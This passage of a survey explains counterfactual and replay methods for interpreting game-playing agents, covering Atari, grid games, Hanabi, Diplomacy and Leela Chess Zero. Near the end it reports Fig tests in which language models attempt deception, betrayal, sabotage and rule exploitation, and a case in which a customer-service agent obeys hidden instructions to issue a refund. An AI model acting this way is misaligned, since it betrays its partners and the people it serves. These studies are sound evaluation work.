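3. Another network learns to predict the action probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make this prediction fail. Whatever bears on the action must then reach the generator through the probabilities. Without this step, the generator ignored them.
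4. To request action a′, the program converts the agent's 256 numbers into a code w of 128 numbers, trained so that nearby codes stand for realistic internal states. It then follows the gradient to a new code w′ that minimizes ‖w′ − w‖² + log(1 − π(w′, a′)), where π(w′, a′) is the probability of a′ after decoding.
5. The generator draws a screen from the new action probabilities and the original 16 numbers.

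In an example from Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens, the new screen has one fewer alien and the agent's action changes from "move left and shoot" to "move right". Some generated images are flawed, such as one from the submarine game Seaquest that shows the player's submarine in two places at once.

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people without expertise in machine learning to rate how real screens looked, from 1 to 6. Real screens averaged 4.97, generated ones 4.00, and those from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The difference between real and generated screens was not statistically significant, but with a gap of nearly one point, that result does not show that people found them equally realistic.

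The second study had 60 participants and two Space Invaders agents with almost the same average score. Olson and colleagues had made one agent flawed by hiding its own ship from it. Participants played the game, watched a video of each agent, and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. Then they looked at ten explanations for each agent, saw a chart of their own answers about what each agent seemed to respond to, and chose again. For half of the participants, the explanations were generated screens, and for the other half, each was the nearest real screen, from 25 million recorded ones, in which the agent took another action.

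| Explanation | Found the flawed agent from the video | Found it after the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Nearest real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

In the first group, nobody had identified the flaw from the video, but 60 per cent did after seeing the explanations. The real screens didn't help, although one passage in the article reports a significant benefit from them, which the article's table contradicts. Even among millions of screens, the nearest one often differed from the original in many ways at once, and in one example the ship that the flawed agent couldn't see was in a different position.

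This is good evidence that the generated screens can reveal one kind of flaw. The task suited the method, because the flawed agent's ship never moved in the screens generated for it, so people only had to notice what stayed the same. Olson and colleagues also used a stronger setting for that agent's generator to make the changes easier to see.

### Does the edited screen change the action?

The five steps don't check whether the agent takes the requested action when shown the finished screen. Huber, Demmler and colleagues, including Olson, ran this check in *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) and found that the agent usually did not. They also proposed a simpler method, which groups screens by the action the agent takes on them and translates a screen from one group to another, much as other programs turn photographs of horses into zebras.

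A generator takes a screen and a requested action and produces a new screen. A discriminator network learns to tell real screens from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The generator learns to produce screens that the discriminator classifies as real and for which it predicts the requested action. The generator must also be able to turn the new screen back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs records of screens and actions but no access to the agent's network.

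| Agent | Requested action follows, Olson and colleagues | Requested action follows, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, rewarded most for eating blue ghosts | 28% | 59% |
| Pacman, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see its ship | 17% | 53% |

With five or six actions available, these rates are well above zero but far from the validity a counterfactual explanation requires. One likely reason is that the generator learns from the discriminator's prediction of the agent's action, not from the agent itself. The agents also normally receive four successive frames, which show motion, but Huber and colleagues repeated the one generated frame four times. This weakens the test, because the lack of motion might change the agent's action even without an edit.

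The low rates are consistent with the success in spotting the flawed agent, because ten screens that all leave the ship in place can expose the flaw even if most of them don't produce the action in the caption. But a user who takes a single caption literally will often be misled.

Huber and colleagues then tested whether people could work out what the three Pacman agents were pursuing. They recruited 90 people online and analysed the answers of 81. Participants saw five situations for each agent, with or without counterfactual screens, and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 points without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL.

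GANterfactual-RL had a large advantage over no explanation, but the groups were not quite comparable after exclusions. Huber and colleagues kept all 30 people who saw no counterfactuals but only 23 of the 30 in the GANterfactual-RL group, partly because they excluded people who never looked at the counterfactuals. Those 23 may have been more careful. Knowing the agents' strategies didn't help people choose the better agent for scoring points or surviving. People who saw counterfactual screens were also no more satisfied than those who saw none.

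All these results concern small networks from an earlier generation of game-playing agents, and each method requires training a new generator for each agent. The results don't show how well people would understand edited screens generated for a larger agent in a more complicated game.

### Editing the simulator instead

Neither generator guarantees a screen that the game could draw. An experimenter with access to the game's code can avoid this problem by changing the game's internal state and letting the game draw the screen. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rewrote Breakout, Space Invaders and the maze game Amidar for this purpose in *TOYBOX*. The user can pause a game at any moment, export its state, change it, and resume.

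Changing the game state is like an intervention, because the game carries the effects through to the screen. If the experimenter moves the ball, for example, every pixel that depends on it changes too. Editing the pixels directly is more like an input change. The drawback of Toybox is that it doesn't search for the smallest edit, so the experimenter has to think of something worth changing.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Observers had noticed that trained agents clear a narrow tunnel through the bricks, and the ball then bounces along the top and removes many at once. Tosch and colleagues tested whether one agent aimed for tunnels. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that hitting it would complete a tunnel. They then measured how long the agent took to hit it. The median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. The agent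 quickly cleared a column near the centre and was slower almost everywhere else, because it kept sending the ball to the same places however the bricks were arranged.

In Space Invaders, researchers removed two of the three shields that protect the player. The agent kept to its usual positions, although an agent that used shields for cover should have spent more time behind the remaining one.

#### Testing what a saliency map suggests

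Edits like these can also test saliency maps. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims in 11 papers that used such maps to interpret game-playing agents. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Many saliency methods blur or cover part of the screen and measure how much the network's output changes. Atrey and colleagues call this a distortion because it changes pixels without changing anything in the game. They distinguish it from edits that change the game state but preserve the feature of interest, such as moving a tunnel sideways, and from "fat-hand" edits, which also change other relevant things. Removing a chess piece is often a fat-hand edit because it opens lines and changes the balance of material along with whatever the experimenter wanted to test.

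Atrey and colleagues' first experiment again used Breakout. The map highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the bricks sideways, and also reflected the screen with and without the ball and paddle. The highlight grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right, and reflecting everything didn't produce a reflected map. The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's position, which rules out a general response to tunnels but not a habit of aiming at tunnels in one part of the screen. Such a habit would fit the behaviour that Tosch and colleagues saw in a differently trained agent.

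The second experiment used Amidar, where the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. The score has no effect on the enemies or the maze. But the game is deterministic, so an agent could use the score as a kind of clock to tell how far along its usual route it is. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways:

- reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps;
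- replaced it with a random number at similar intervals;
- fixed it for the whole game;
- started it at 3,000 and counted down.

The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, and the loss was especially large with the erratic scores. Its play depended on the score, as the map had suggested, but the maps didn't show how. The highlight on the score stayed much the same under all four edits, while the loss of reward varied. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in the highlight ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

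The third experiment tested whether enemies in Amidar were highlighted more strongly when they were closer to the player, as they seemed to be. Across 1,000 recorded frames, one of the five enemies showed this pattern, with a correlation of −0.28 between its distance from the player and the strength of its highlighting. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlation for that enemy was −0.03. Something other than distance had produced the pattern in the recorded frames, so the recordings were misleading in the same way as the clinic records that favoured the worse treatment.

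Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but not for confirming them. Their experiments support this for the agents and games they tested. Editing the game state can confirm or refute a hypothesis, provided researchers first state what the agent should do if the hypothesis is true.

### States the agent can reach

An exact edit can still describe a state that would never occur in play. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches only for states that the agent could reach from the current one. It looks for a sequence of actions and reports where they lead, so it differs from an ordinary search for a counterfactual state much as recourse differs from changing a loan file.

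RACCER builds a tree. The current state is the root, each branch is an action, and the program uses the game itself to find the state that follows. If chance affects the result, it samples several outcomes. It scores each state by three measures, where lower is better:

- Reachability is the number of actions needed to get there, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself.
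- Stochastic uncertainty is the share of simulated attempts that do not end in a state where the agent takes the requested action.

The program extends the tree from promising states and also tries neglected ones. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent wouldn't take the requested action and returns the remaining state with the lowest total.

Suppose one path takes two actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the requested action follows in nine attempts out of ten. With a limit of 20 actions and equal weights, the total is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. A single action that the agent would choose only 5 per cent of the time, but that always leads to the requested action, gets 0.05 + 0.95 + 0 = 1.0. RACCER favours the longer path, which has the lower total, because it reflects better what this agent does. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example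 of an agent that needs a key to open a door. The explanation "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading if the agent always prefers the blue key.

Tests of the method used two small grid games. In one, the agent moves around a 5 × 5 board to shoot a dragon, and trees and walls that block its aim can grow back. In the other, the agent crosses a frozen lake where its moves sometimes fail.

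| Measure | Dragon, GANterfactual-RL | Dragon, RACCER | Lake, GANterfactual-RL | Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that get an answer | 100% | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% |
| Answers that the rules allow | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Answers in which the agent takes the requested action | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it uses the game's own rules and throws away every state that doesn't work. However, it sometimes returns no answer. In the dragon game this happened for 123 of 500 requests, but in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never take the requested action, which leaves 43 real failures, or 8.6 per cent. On the lake there were 5 real failures in 400, or 1.25 per cent, which the article misprints as 0.0125 per cent. The comparison also puts GANterfactual-RL at a disadvantage, because it was designed for images.

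In a study of 121 people, after exclusions, those who saw RACCER's explanations of the dragon game predicted the agent's actions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those who saw GANterfactual-RL's. The RACCER group was no better at choosing which of two agents suited a given goal. Both groups received explanations, so the study didn't test whether either kind was better than none.

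Using reachable states also changes the question slightly. By the time the agent reaches one, it has moved and other things may have changed, so the state may not isolate what the original choice depended on. Gajcin and Dusparic accordingly say their explanations are about how changes to the current state can affect future outcomes.

### Beyond gridworlds and Atari

Puri and colleagues edited chess and Go positions in 2019, and the 2022 attack on KataGo was a search for small edits that change a move. The claim by Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) that counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents had so far been applied only in simplified environments like gridworlds and Atari games is therefore too strong. It fits the user studies of Olson and colleagues, GANterfactual-RL and RACCER. At most, it holds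 for methods that aim to give users a complete counterfactual state, which was not the aim of Puri and colleagues or of the KataGo attack.

The same article also uses a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. At each step, an agent decides how many bikes to move between two of five stations, using 38 features such as the weather, the type of day and the number of bikes at each station. Gajcin and colleagues applied GANterfactual-RL, adapted to work without images, and three versions of RACCER to 100 of the agent's decisions.

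All four methods found an alternative state for 99 per cent of the decisions. The task was easier than on the grids because any different action counted. The agent chooses a source, a destination and up to ten bikes, which gives 250 combinations, so a state in which it moved seven bikes instead of six would have counted. All of RACCER's states obeyed basic rules, such as not putting more bikes at a station than it has room for, compared with 82 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's.

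GANterfactual-RL took more than half a day to train, then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. RACCER needed no training, but its original version took over three minutes per counterfactual. A faster version, which replaces the tree search with an evolutionary search, took 35 seconds.

None of the four methods made small edits. The original RACCER changed the fewest features, an average of 31 per cent, or about 12 of the 38. GANterfactual-RL changed 69 per cent, or about 26. An operator who asks why the agent sent six bikes to a station would have to work out which of those changes affected the decision.

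## Changing actions, rules or opponents and replaying the game

The edited states of the bike-sharing agent show what it would do in other circumstances, but not whether the day would have gone better if it had moved fewer bikes. An experimenter can test that with replay, which means restoring a game to an earlier point, changing one thing (a move, a rule or another player) and running the game from there.

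Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, describe a simulator that can do this. At each step t, the game has a state wₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ, updates its memory mₜ and takes an action aₜ. A random seed ω supplies every chance event:

wₜ = W(wₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, ω)

oₜ = O(wₜ, ω)

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, oₜ, ω)

aₜ = A(mₜ, ω)

These equations form a structural causal model, and forcing an action is an intervention on aₜ at one step. To replay the game from an earlier point, the experimenter has to restore the agent's memory as well as the game, since an agent that remembers later moves is not in the state it was in at that point.

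### New chance events or the same ones

Suppose an agent has to cross a gap in the ice. A jump succeeds half the time and a careful step 80 per cent of the time. The agent jumped and fell in. Would the careful step have got it across?

One way to answer is to restore the game, force the careful step and continue from there many times with new random numbers. About 80 per cent of the runs will succeed. This answers the question at Pearl's level of intervention, because it gives the effect of an action in this state. It does not use what can be inferred from the fall about chance in the actual run.

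The other way is to keep the chance events as they were. Suppose the game draws a number between 0 and 1, and a jump succeeds if the number is below 0.5 and a careful step if it is below 0.8. The jump failed, so the number was at least 0.5. Three-fifths of the numbers from 0.5 to 1 are below 0.8, so the careful step would have had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding. If the simulator recorded the number as 0.7, the step would certainly have succeeded. Both answers are interventional counterfactuals, at Pearl's third level.

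Counterfactual probabilities depend on how the game uses the random number. In another version of the game, a careful step might succeed whenever the number is above 0.2. It would still succeed 80 per cent of the time, but every number that makes a jump fail would now make the step succeed, so the counterfactual probability would be 100 per cent. Fresh runs cannot distinguish the two versions, however many are made. An experimenter who has the code can check which version is correct, but without it they have to assume how the game uses the number.

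A common assumption is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag proposed for this purpose in 2019. If an action leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ, the model supposes that

outcome = the i with the largest value of log pᵢ + Gᵢ

where each Gᵢ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution. This particular distribution makes each outcome i occur with exactly the probability pᵢ. To replay a step, one samples values of Gᵢ that would have produced the observed outcome, keeps them, and puts in the probabilities for the new action. In the ice example this gives 60 per cent. More generally, the observed outcome can give way only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. That rules out arbitrary switches, but data on how often each outcome occurs cannot confirm that a game works this way.

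Shared random numbers are also useful for estimating only averages. If jumps and careful steps use independent draws, the difference between their results has a variance of 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 per pair of runs. With the same draws in the first version of the game, the variance is 0.21, so about half as many runs give the same precision. Averaging over many seeds still estimates the effect of an intervention, while a counterfactual about one run requires the draws from that run.

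Chance events are hard to restore correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark where tools sometimes fail at random, then continued each one with a fixed policy. Copies restored with the same seed matched one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time and in 20 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots did not record how many random numbers the program had already used, so every copy restarted the sequence at the same wrong place. Restoring the position removed all the differences. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the error, nor would comparing the final grades, which were the same throughout.

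A changed action can cause a similar problem even after a perfect restoration. If the careful step uses one fewer random number than the jump, every later event gets a different number. Giving each source of chance its own sequence of random numbers avoids this.

### Agents that look alike until something changes

Déletang and colleagues used their simulator to distinguish between explanations that fit an agent's ordinary behaviour equally well. They worked with small grid games and trained the agents themselves.

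In one game, an agent walks down a corridor and turns left or right to collect a pill. The pill is always on the left when the floor is sand and on the right when it is grass. An agent that always finds the pill may be looking for the pill or reading the floor. The experimenters moved the pill to a random side without changing the floor. An agent that had trained only on the two usual combinations now found it about half the time, while one that had trained on all four combinations still almost always found it. When the experimenters set the floor at random instead, the first agent's choice followed the floor. (The article's table appears to swap the labels for grass and sand.)

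In another game, a tile at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end, and the agent can see only one square around itself. An agent can remember the direction, or it can use its position instead, by moving to the wall on that side as soon as it sees the tile, following the wall, and turning the same way at the end. The experimenters let each agent see the tile and then moved the agent to the opposite wall. An agent with memory went back and collected the reward, while one without memory followed the new wall and usually turned the wrong way.

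| Agent | Intervention | Correct turns before | Correct turns after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two combinations of floor and pill | Move the pill | 99–100% | 47–54% |
| Trained on all four combinations | Move the pill | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| With memory | Push to the other wall | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Without memory | Push to the other wall | 98–99% | 0–11% |

These results are clear, but the experimenters knew what to change because they knew how they had built the agents. Déletang and colleagues say the main challenge of their method is finding the right hypotheses and experiments. Moving the pill would show that the first agent was not tracking it, but an experimenter would need a further guess to work out that the agent was tracking the floor.

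A third game illustrates counterfactual reasoning without a simulator. Two rooms each contain a red and a green reward, and one room's gate opens at random. An unknown agent enters the left room and takes the red reward. The counterfactual question is whether it would have taken red if the right gate had opened instead. With access to the agent and the game, one could reset them, open the right gate and see which reward the agent takes. Déletang and colleagues instead assumed that the agent preferred either red or green, with equal probability, and trained one agent of each type to measure how reliably it took its preferred reward.

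The observation makes it 99.6 per cent probable that the agent loves red. The probability that it would have taken red in the other room is then about 0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004, or 99.2 per cent. This near-certainty depends on the list of possible agents. An agent that preferred red on the left and green on the right would fit the same observation but lead to the opposite answer.

### Whether the players know about the change

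Changing a game with several players also raises the question of whether the players can adapt to the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) distinguishes interventions that happen before the players choose their policies from those that happen afterwards.

In their example, a firm decides whether to hire a worker. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether the worker is hard-working. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Getting a degree lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2.

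The effect of an intervention can depend on whether other players know about it before choosing their policies. Suppose half of all workers are hard-working, everyone gets a degree, and the firm hires only graduates. Nobody can then do better by changing only their own policy. Now suppose someone prevents all workers from getting degrees. If the firm has already fixed its policy, it hires no one. If it knows about the change before choosing, it hires everyone, because hiring everyone brings an average gain of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, while rejecting everyone brings an average loss of 0.5.

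Earlier work on causal games assumed that either every player knew about an intervention or none did. Mishra and colleagues allow each player to know about some interventions and not others. They also prove that any intervention on such a game can be broken into four kinds of operation: fixing a variable, fixing the rule that determines a variable, adding a variable and removing one.

Replaying a trained network usually corresponds to the case of the firm that has already fixed its policy. The network can react to a changed board because its policy covers many boards, but it cannot learn a better policy without retraining. Replay is therefore suitable for investigating what the present agent would have done, but it is a poor guide to what would happen after a permanent rule change, when players would have time to adjust. A language model given the new rules before the game can plan for them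 without retraining, so its replay is closer to the case in which the firm knows.

### Finding a better sequence of moves

To find out how a lost game could have been won, an experimenter has to choose which actions to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), Tsirtsis, De and Gomez-Rodriguez look for the sequence with the best expected outcome among those that differ from the original in at most k actions. This limit serves the same purpose as sparsity in explanations of a loan refusal.

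Suppose the agent on the ice had to cross two gaps. It tried to jump across both, cleared the first and fell into the second. The table compares the probability of success when careful steps replace one or both jumps.

| Jumps replaced | New chance events throughout | Chance events of the actual run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| First | 40% | 0% |
| Second | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 64% | 60% |

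The two single changes look equally good when chance events are drawn again. With the events of the actual run, only the second change matters, because the first jump succeeded anyway. An adviser planning the next attempt should use the middle column and recommend two careful steps. Someone asking where this attempt went wrong should use the last column, where also changing the first jump adds nothing.

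Trying every sequence soon becomes impossible, since 20 steps with four actions each allow about a trillion of them. Tsirtsis and colleagues use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. For each state s, time t and number c of changes still available, they compute

V(s, t, c) = max over a: r(s, a) + Σ P′ₜ(s′ given s, a) × V(s′, t + 1, c′)

Here r is the immediate reward, and c′ equals c if a is the original action at time t and c − 1 otherwise. P′ₜ is the probability of the next state under the Gumbel-max model, given what happened at that time in the actual run. The program reuses each value of V instead of following every sequence separately, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

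Tsirtsis and colleagues also applied the method to records of cognitive behavioural therapy. Nobody can return a patient to an earlier session, so those answers depend on the estimated probabilities and the Gumbel-max assumption. In a game whose code is available, an experimenter can play the recommended sequence and see whether it wins.

#### Forcing a move in Diplomacy

Some games have too many moves for this. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War and give orders to all their units at the same time. Each turn allows an estimated 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ joint actions. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, therefore start from a particular action and estimate its value to every player:

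1. Restore the position and force one player, say Austria, to take the action.
2. Draw the other players' actions from their policies and play out the turn.
3. Score the result for each player by adding the reward to a neural network's estimate of how the rest of the game will go.
4. Repeat many times and average each player's scores.

In one position, Austria attacks Venice while helping Turkey stop Italy from taking Constantinople. Judged by the averages, the move is friendly to Turkey and hostile to Italy. To compare it with a counterfactual action, such as leaving Venice alone, one can force that action from the same position and take the difference between the two sets of averages. Orner and colleagues also provide a method for finding alternatives.

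The players move simultaneously, so nobody can respond to Austria within the simulated turn. Italy's likely retaliation is reflected only in the network's estimate of the resulting position. If that estimate is wrong about how Italy would retaliate, running more simulations of the same turn will not correct it. Simulating more turns could reveal the retaliation, as long as the simulated players respond like the real ones.

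### What it costs to bar a move

One can also forbid an action and see how well the agent does without it. A fall in the score doesn't show that the agent needed that action in particular, since interfering with any frequent action may lower the score. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) control for this in a study of the card game Hanabi.

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. They cooperate to play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and the team loses a life for each wrong play. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Regular partners develop conventions that give hints an extra meaning, such as "play this card now".

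Fukushima and Puphal look for conventions by calculating how probable it is that each play will fail if hints mean only what they literally say:

convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual failure rate

The study covers agents at five levels of training. Agents at the first level learn to take hints literally, and those at later levels can read more into them. At level 5, two-fifths of plays come straight after a partner has named the card's colour. Since the colour doesn't reveal the number, these plays should fail 41.1 per cent of the time, but only 0.8 per cent do. The agents evidently treat the hint as an instruction to play the card.

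The gap doesn't show how much the agents depend on a convention, because it could also arise if a partner tends to hint at cards that are safe to play. To measure that dependence, Fukushima and Puphal sorted plays into categories by the hints and other circumstances that preceded them. Whenever a level-5 agent chose a play in a forbidden category, the program made it take its next-best action instead. In control games, the program blocked plays equally often but at random. All versions used the same 1,000 decks, so lucky deals could not explain the differences.

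| Plays that the program blocked | Change in score |
|---|---|
| The category with the largest contribution to the gap | −0.39 |
| Random plays, blocked as often as that category | −0.27 |
| The top eight categories, blocked one at a time and the losses added up | −0.77 |
| The top eight categories, blocked together | −1.84 |
| All immediate plays after a colour hint | −2.03 |
| All plays of cards known only by colour | −5.77 |

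Blocking the leading convention lowered the score by 0.39 points (first row), but random blocking, the control, accounted for most of that loss. The remaining 0.12 points has a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.25 to a gain of 0.01, so it could be zero. Blocking another of the eight categories raised the score slightly compared with random blocking, in both the original experiment and a replication.

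The agents lose so little because they find substitutes. When they could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, they often played it a turn later. The share of plays on cards hinted at earlier rose from 34 to 66 per cent, and these plays failed no more often than before. This resembles the loan refused on two grounds, where removing either ground alone does not change the decision. Blocking eight categories together also removes many of the substitutes, and the agents lose 1.08 points more than the sum of the losses from blocking each category separately. This comparison uses raw losses, so it cannot by itself rule out that general disruption also grows faster than the number of blocked plays.

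The agents' policies stayed fixed. Agents retrained under the new restrictions would probably find better substitutes, so Fukushima and Puphal treat the losses as upper bounds on what such agents would lose.

They also analysed people's games, but only by observation. Human players had a larger gap than any of the agents, 26.2 percentage points compared with 21.7 at level 5. Much of the difference involved hints about one card that meant the partner should play another. When people played a card with no hints on it straight after a colour hint about a different card, the literal probability of failure was 69.6 per cent, but the actual failure rate was 5.7 per cent. The agents make such plays too rarely for blocking to measure the convention's value. The human players came from a community that teaches its conventions, so casual players may differ.

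### Other players and new rules

Changing another player can show what an agent was responding to. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model run such experiments in a driving simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, or make one act differently from a chosen moment, and the simulator reruns the scene. In one example, a user asks why a car changed lanes. When the simulator reruns the scene without a second car that had moved into the first car's path, the first car stays in its lane, so the explanation mentions the second car.

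The method raised correctness ratings by at least 7.7 per cent over baseline explanations for all five language models tested. It also raised accuracy at predicting the car's goal by 23 per cent for four of them. Another language model gave the ratings and made the predictions, so the results don't show that people understood the cars better.

Games can also be redesigned to bring out a particular behaviour. Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026), in *Fig*, automate this for language models. A user describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and the system does the following:

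1. A language model defines the behaviour and divides it into as many as 15 narrower ones.
2. It selects suitable games from a catalogue of 135 text games, and also invents new ones.
3. It proposes changes to the rules, to the other players, or to what the tested model reads. Each design must leave the model a feasible way to avoid the behaviour.
4. A coding agent writes the modified game. It also writes two scripted players, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and the system rejects the game if both produce the same actions or results.
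5. The tested models play to win. A language model judges whether they attempted the behaviour, and automatic checks look for evidence in the game's records.

In one auction game, a player has 100 coins to bid on three items. The original game rejects bids of 70, 70 and 0 because they total more than 100, while a modified version accepts them because it checks each bid separately. The player learns about the rule change and faces a scripted opponent. Attempts to exploit the loophole rose from 2 of 15 games to 13 of 15.

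Gu and colleagues produced 204 working scenarios for six behaviours and tested five models from different companies, running three games per model in each scenario. On average, the models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2 per cent of games. This figure alone doesn't measure the interventions' effect, because the models might have behaved the same way in the original games. Only 60 scenarios had a matching control; the others often lacked one because the intervention itself created the opportunity for the behaviour. In the 60 scenarios with controls, the attempt rate was an average of 10.9 percentage points higher after the intervention.

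| Behaviour | Attempts, all scenarios | Scenarios with controls | Rise over controls, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 79.6% | 16 | 14.7 (−2.7 to 35.1) |
| Exploitation | 30.3% | 7 | 20.0 (1.1 to 44.4) |
| Deception | 54.8% | 12 | 5.9 (−4.5 to 17.6) |
| Covert coordination | 13.3% | 7 | −0.2 (−4.3 to 3.8) |
| Betrayal | 49.7% | 8 | 9.4 (−15.2 to 31.9) |
| Sabotage | 43.1% | 10 | 16.0 (2.0 to 32.0) |
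| Average | 45.2% | 60 | 10.9 (4.2 to 18.1) |

The average rise is clearly above zero, but the evidence for individual behaviours is weaker. Half of all betrayal games contained an attempted betrayal, but the results from the eight controlled scenarios are consistent with anything from a large increase in betrayal to a small decrease. Cooperation was sometimes already so common that it could hardly increase. In one game about dividing resources, it rose from 14 of 15 games to 15 of 15 when a partner offered a profitable split and kept to it.

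In one trading game, Fig gives the tested model, Claude Haiku 4.5, an opportunity for betrayal. The model's partner, a language model that also follows some programmed moves, proposes a two-stage exchange and goes first. Claude Haiku 4.5 refuses at first but later accepts, and receives two units of ore for one of wheat. It could now keep the gain and refuse the second stage, but it makes the return offer it had promised.

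Gu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the same game that could affect the result. Before the model accepted, the partner had announced that cooperation was over, but its programmed part made the concession anyway. Human reviewers still found partners that combine a program with a language model realistic in 29 of 30 games, compared with 13 of 30 for fully scripted partners.

Fig searches for changes that make a behaviour more likely, rather than for the smallest change that would have prevented an observed one. Its changes are often large, and 168 of the 177 scenarios based on existing games combine several kinds of intervention. If betrayal rises after Fig has altered the scoring and made the partner more trusting, the comparison measures the combined effect of both changes. Finding out which one mattered would require replaying the game with each change on its own.

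### Replaying language-model agents outside games

The same methods can help to explain why a language-model agent failed at an office task. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contained hidden instructions. His program restores the agent to each step in turn, lets the model choose again, continues the task from there many times and measures how often the bad refund still occurs. This can make harmless early steps appear responsible. Suppose the agent looks up the order, then decides on the refund, and would decide against it half the time. Repeating the lookup also repeats the decision, so repeating either step cuts the failure rate from 100 to 50 per cent. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically clear difference. For failures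 that require two bad steps together, the program uses Shapley values to divide responsibility. In an artificial test with two equally responsible steps and one irrelevant one, it assigned them 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. The program has been validated only on artificial cases like this, with known answers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who explains an agent's failure by its history should run such an experiment, and should first measure how closely an unchanged replay matches the original run. For models that run on a provider's servers, an exact match may be impossible, because the same input can produce different outputs even at the least random setting. The experiment then has to compare many unchanged replays with many changed ones.

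## Changing the internal activations of a chess network

Suppose a chess program sacrifices a knight, and moving one black pawn makes it choose a different move. Two different programs could behave like this. One has learned that sacrifices tend to win when the pawns around the enemy king stand in a certain way. The other calculates that Black must capture the knight and that a rook can then give checkmate. Moving the pawn changes both programs' choice, because it breaks the pattern and also prevents the checkmate. Changing the input therefore shows that a feature matters but not how the program uses it. To find that out, an experimenter has to change something inside the program.

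In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) changed the internal activations of the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines this network with a search program that explores possible continuations, but they used the network alone. It takes in a position and returns a probability for each legal move. Without the search program, any looking ahead has to happen within the network's 15 layers.

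The network's activations, the values it computes between input and output, include a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Every layer updates these lists. At the end, the score of a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the middle layers might similarly store information about later moves in the lists for the squares of those moves.

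### One patch, step by step

In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Activation patching replaces some of the network's activations with those from another input:

1. Run the network on the original position and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on a slightly edited position, where the knight move is no longer good, and save the activations.
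3. Run the original position again, but after one chosen layer, overwrite the numbers for one square with the saved numbers for the same square and layer. The later layers then continue from the altered values.
4. Measure how much the probability of the knight move has fallen.

The third step is an intervention in Pearl's sense. If the probability falls, the overwritten activations held information that differs between the two positions and that the network uses. With 15 layers and 64 squares, there are 960 such patches for each position.

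Jenner and colleagues measure the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. For example, a fall of 1.88 lowers that probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent.

### Searching for the edited position

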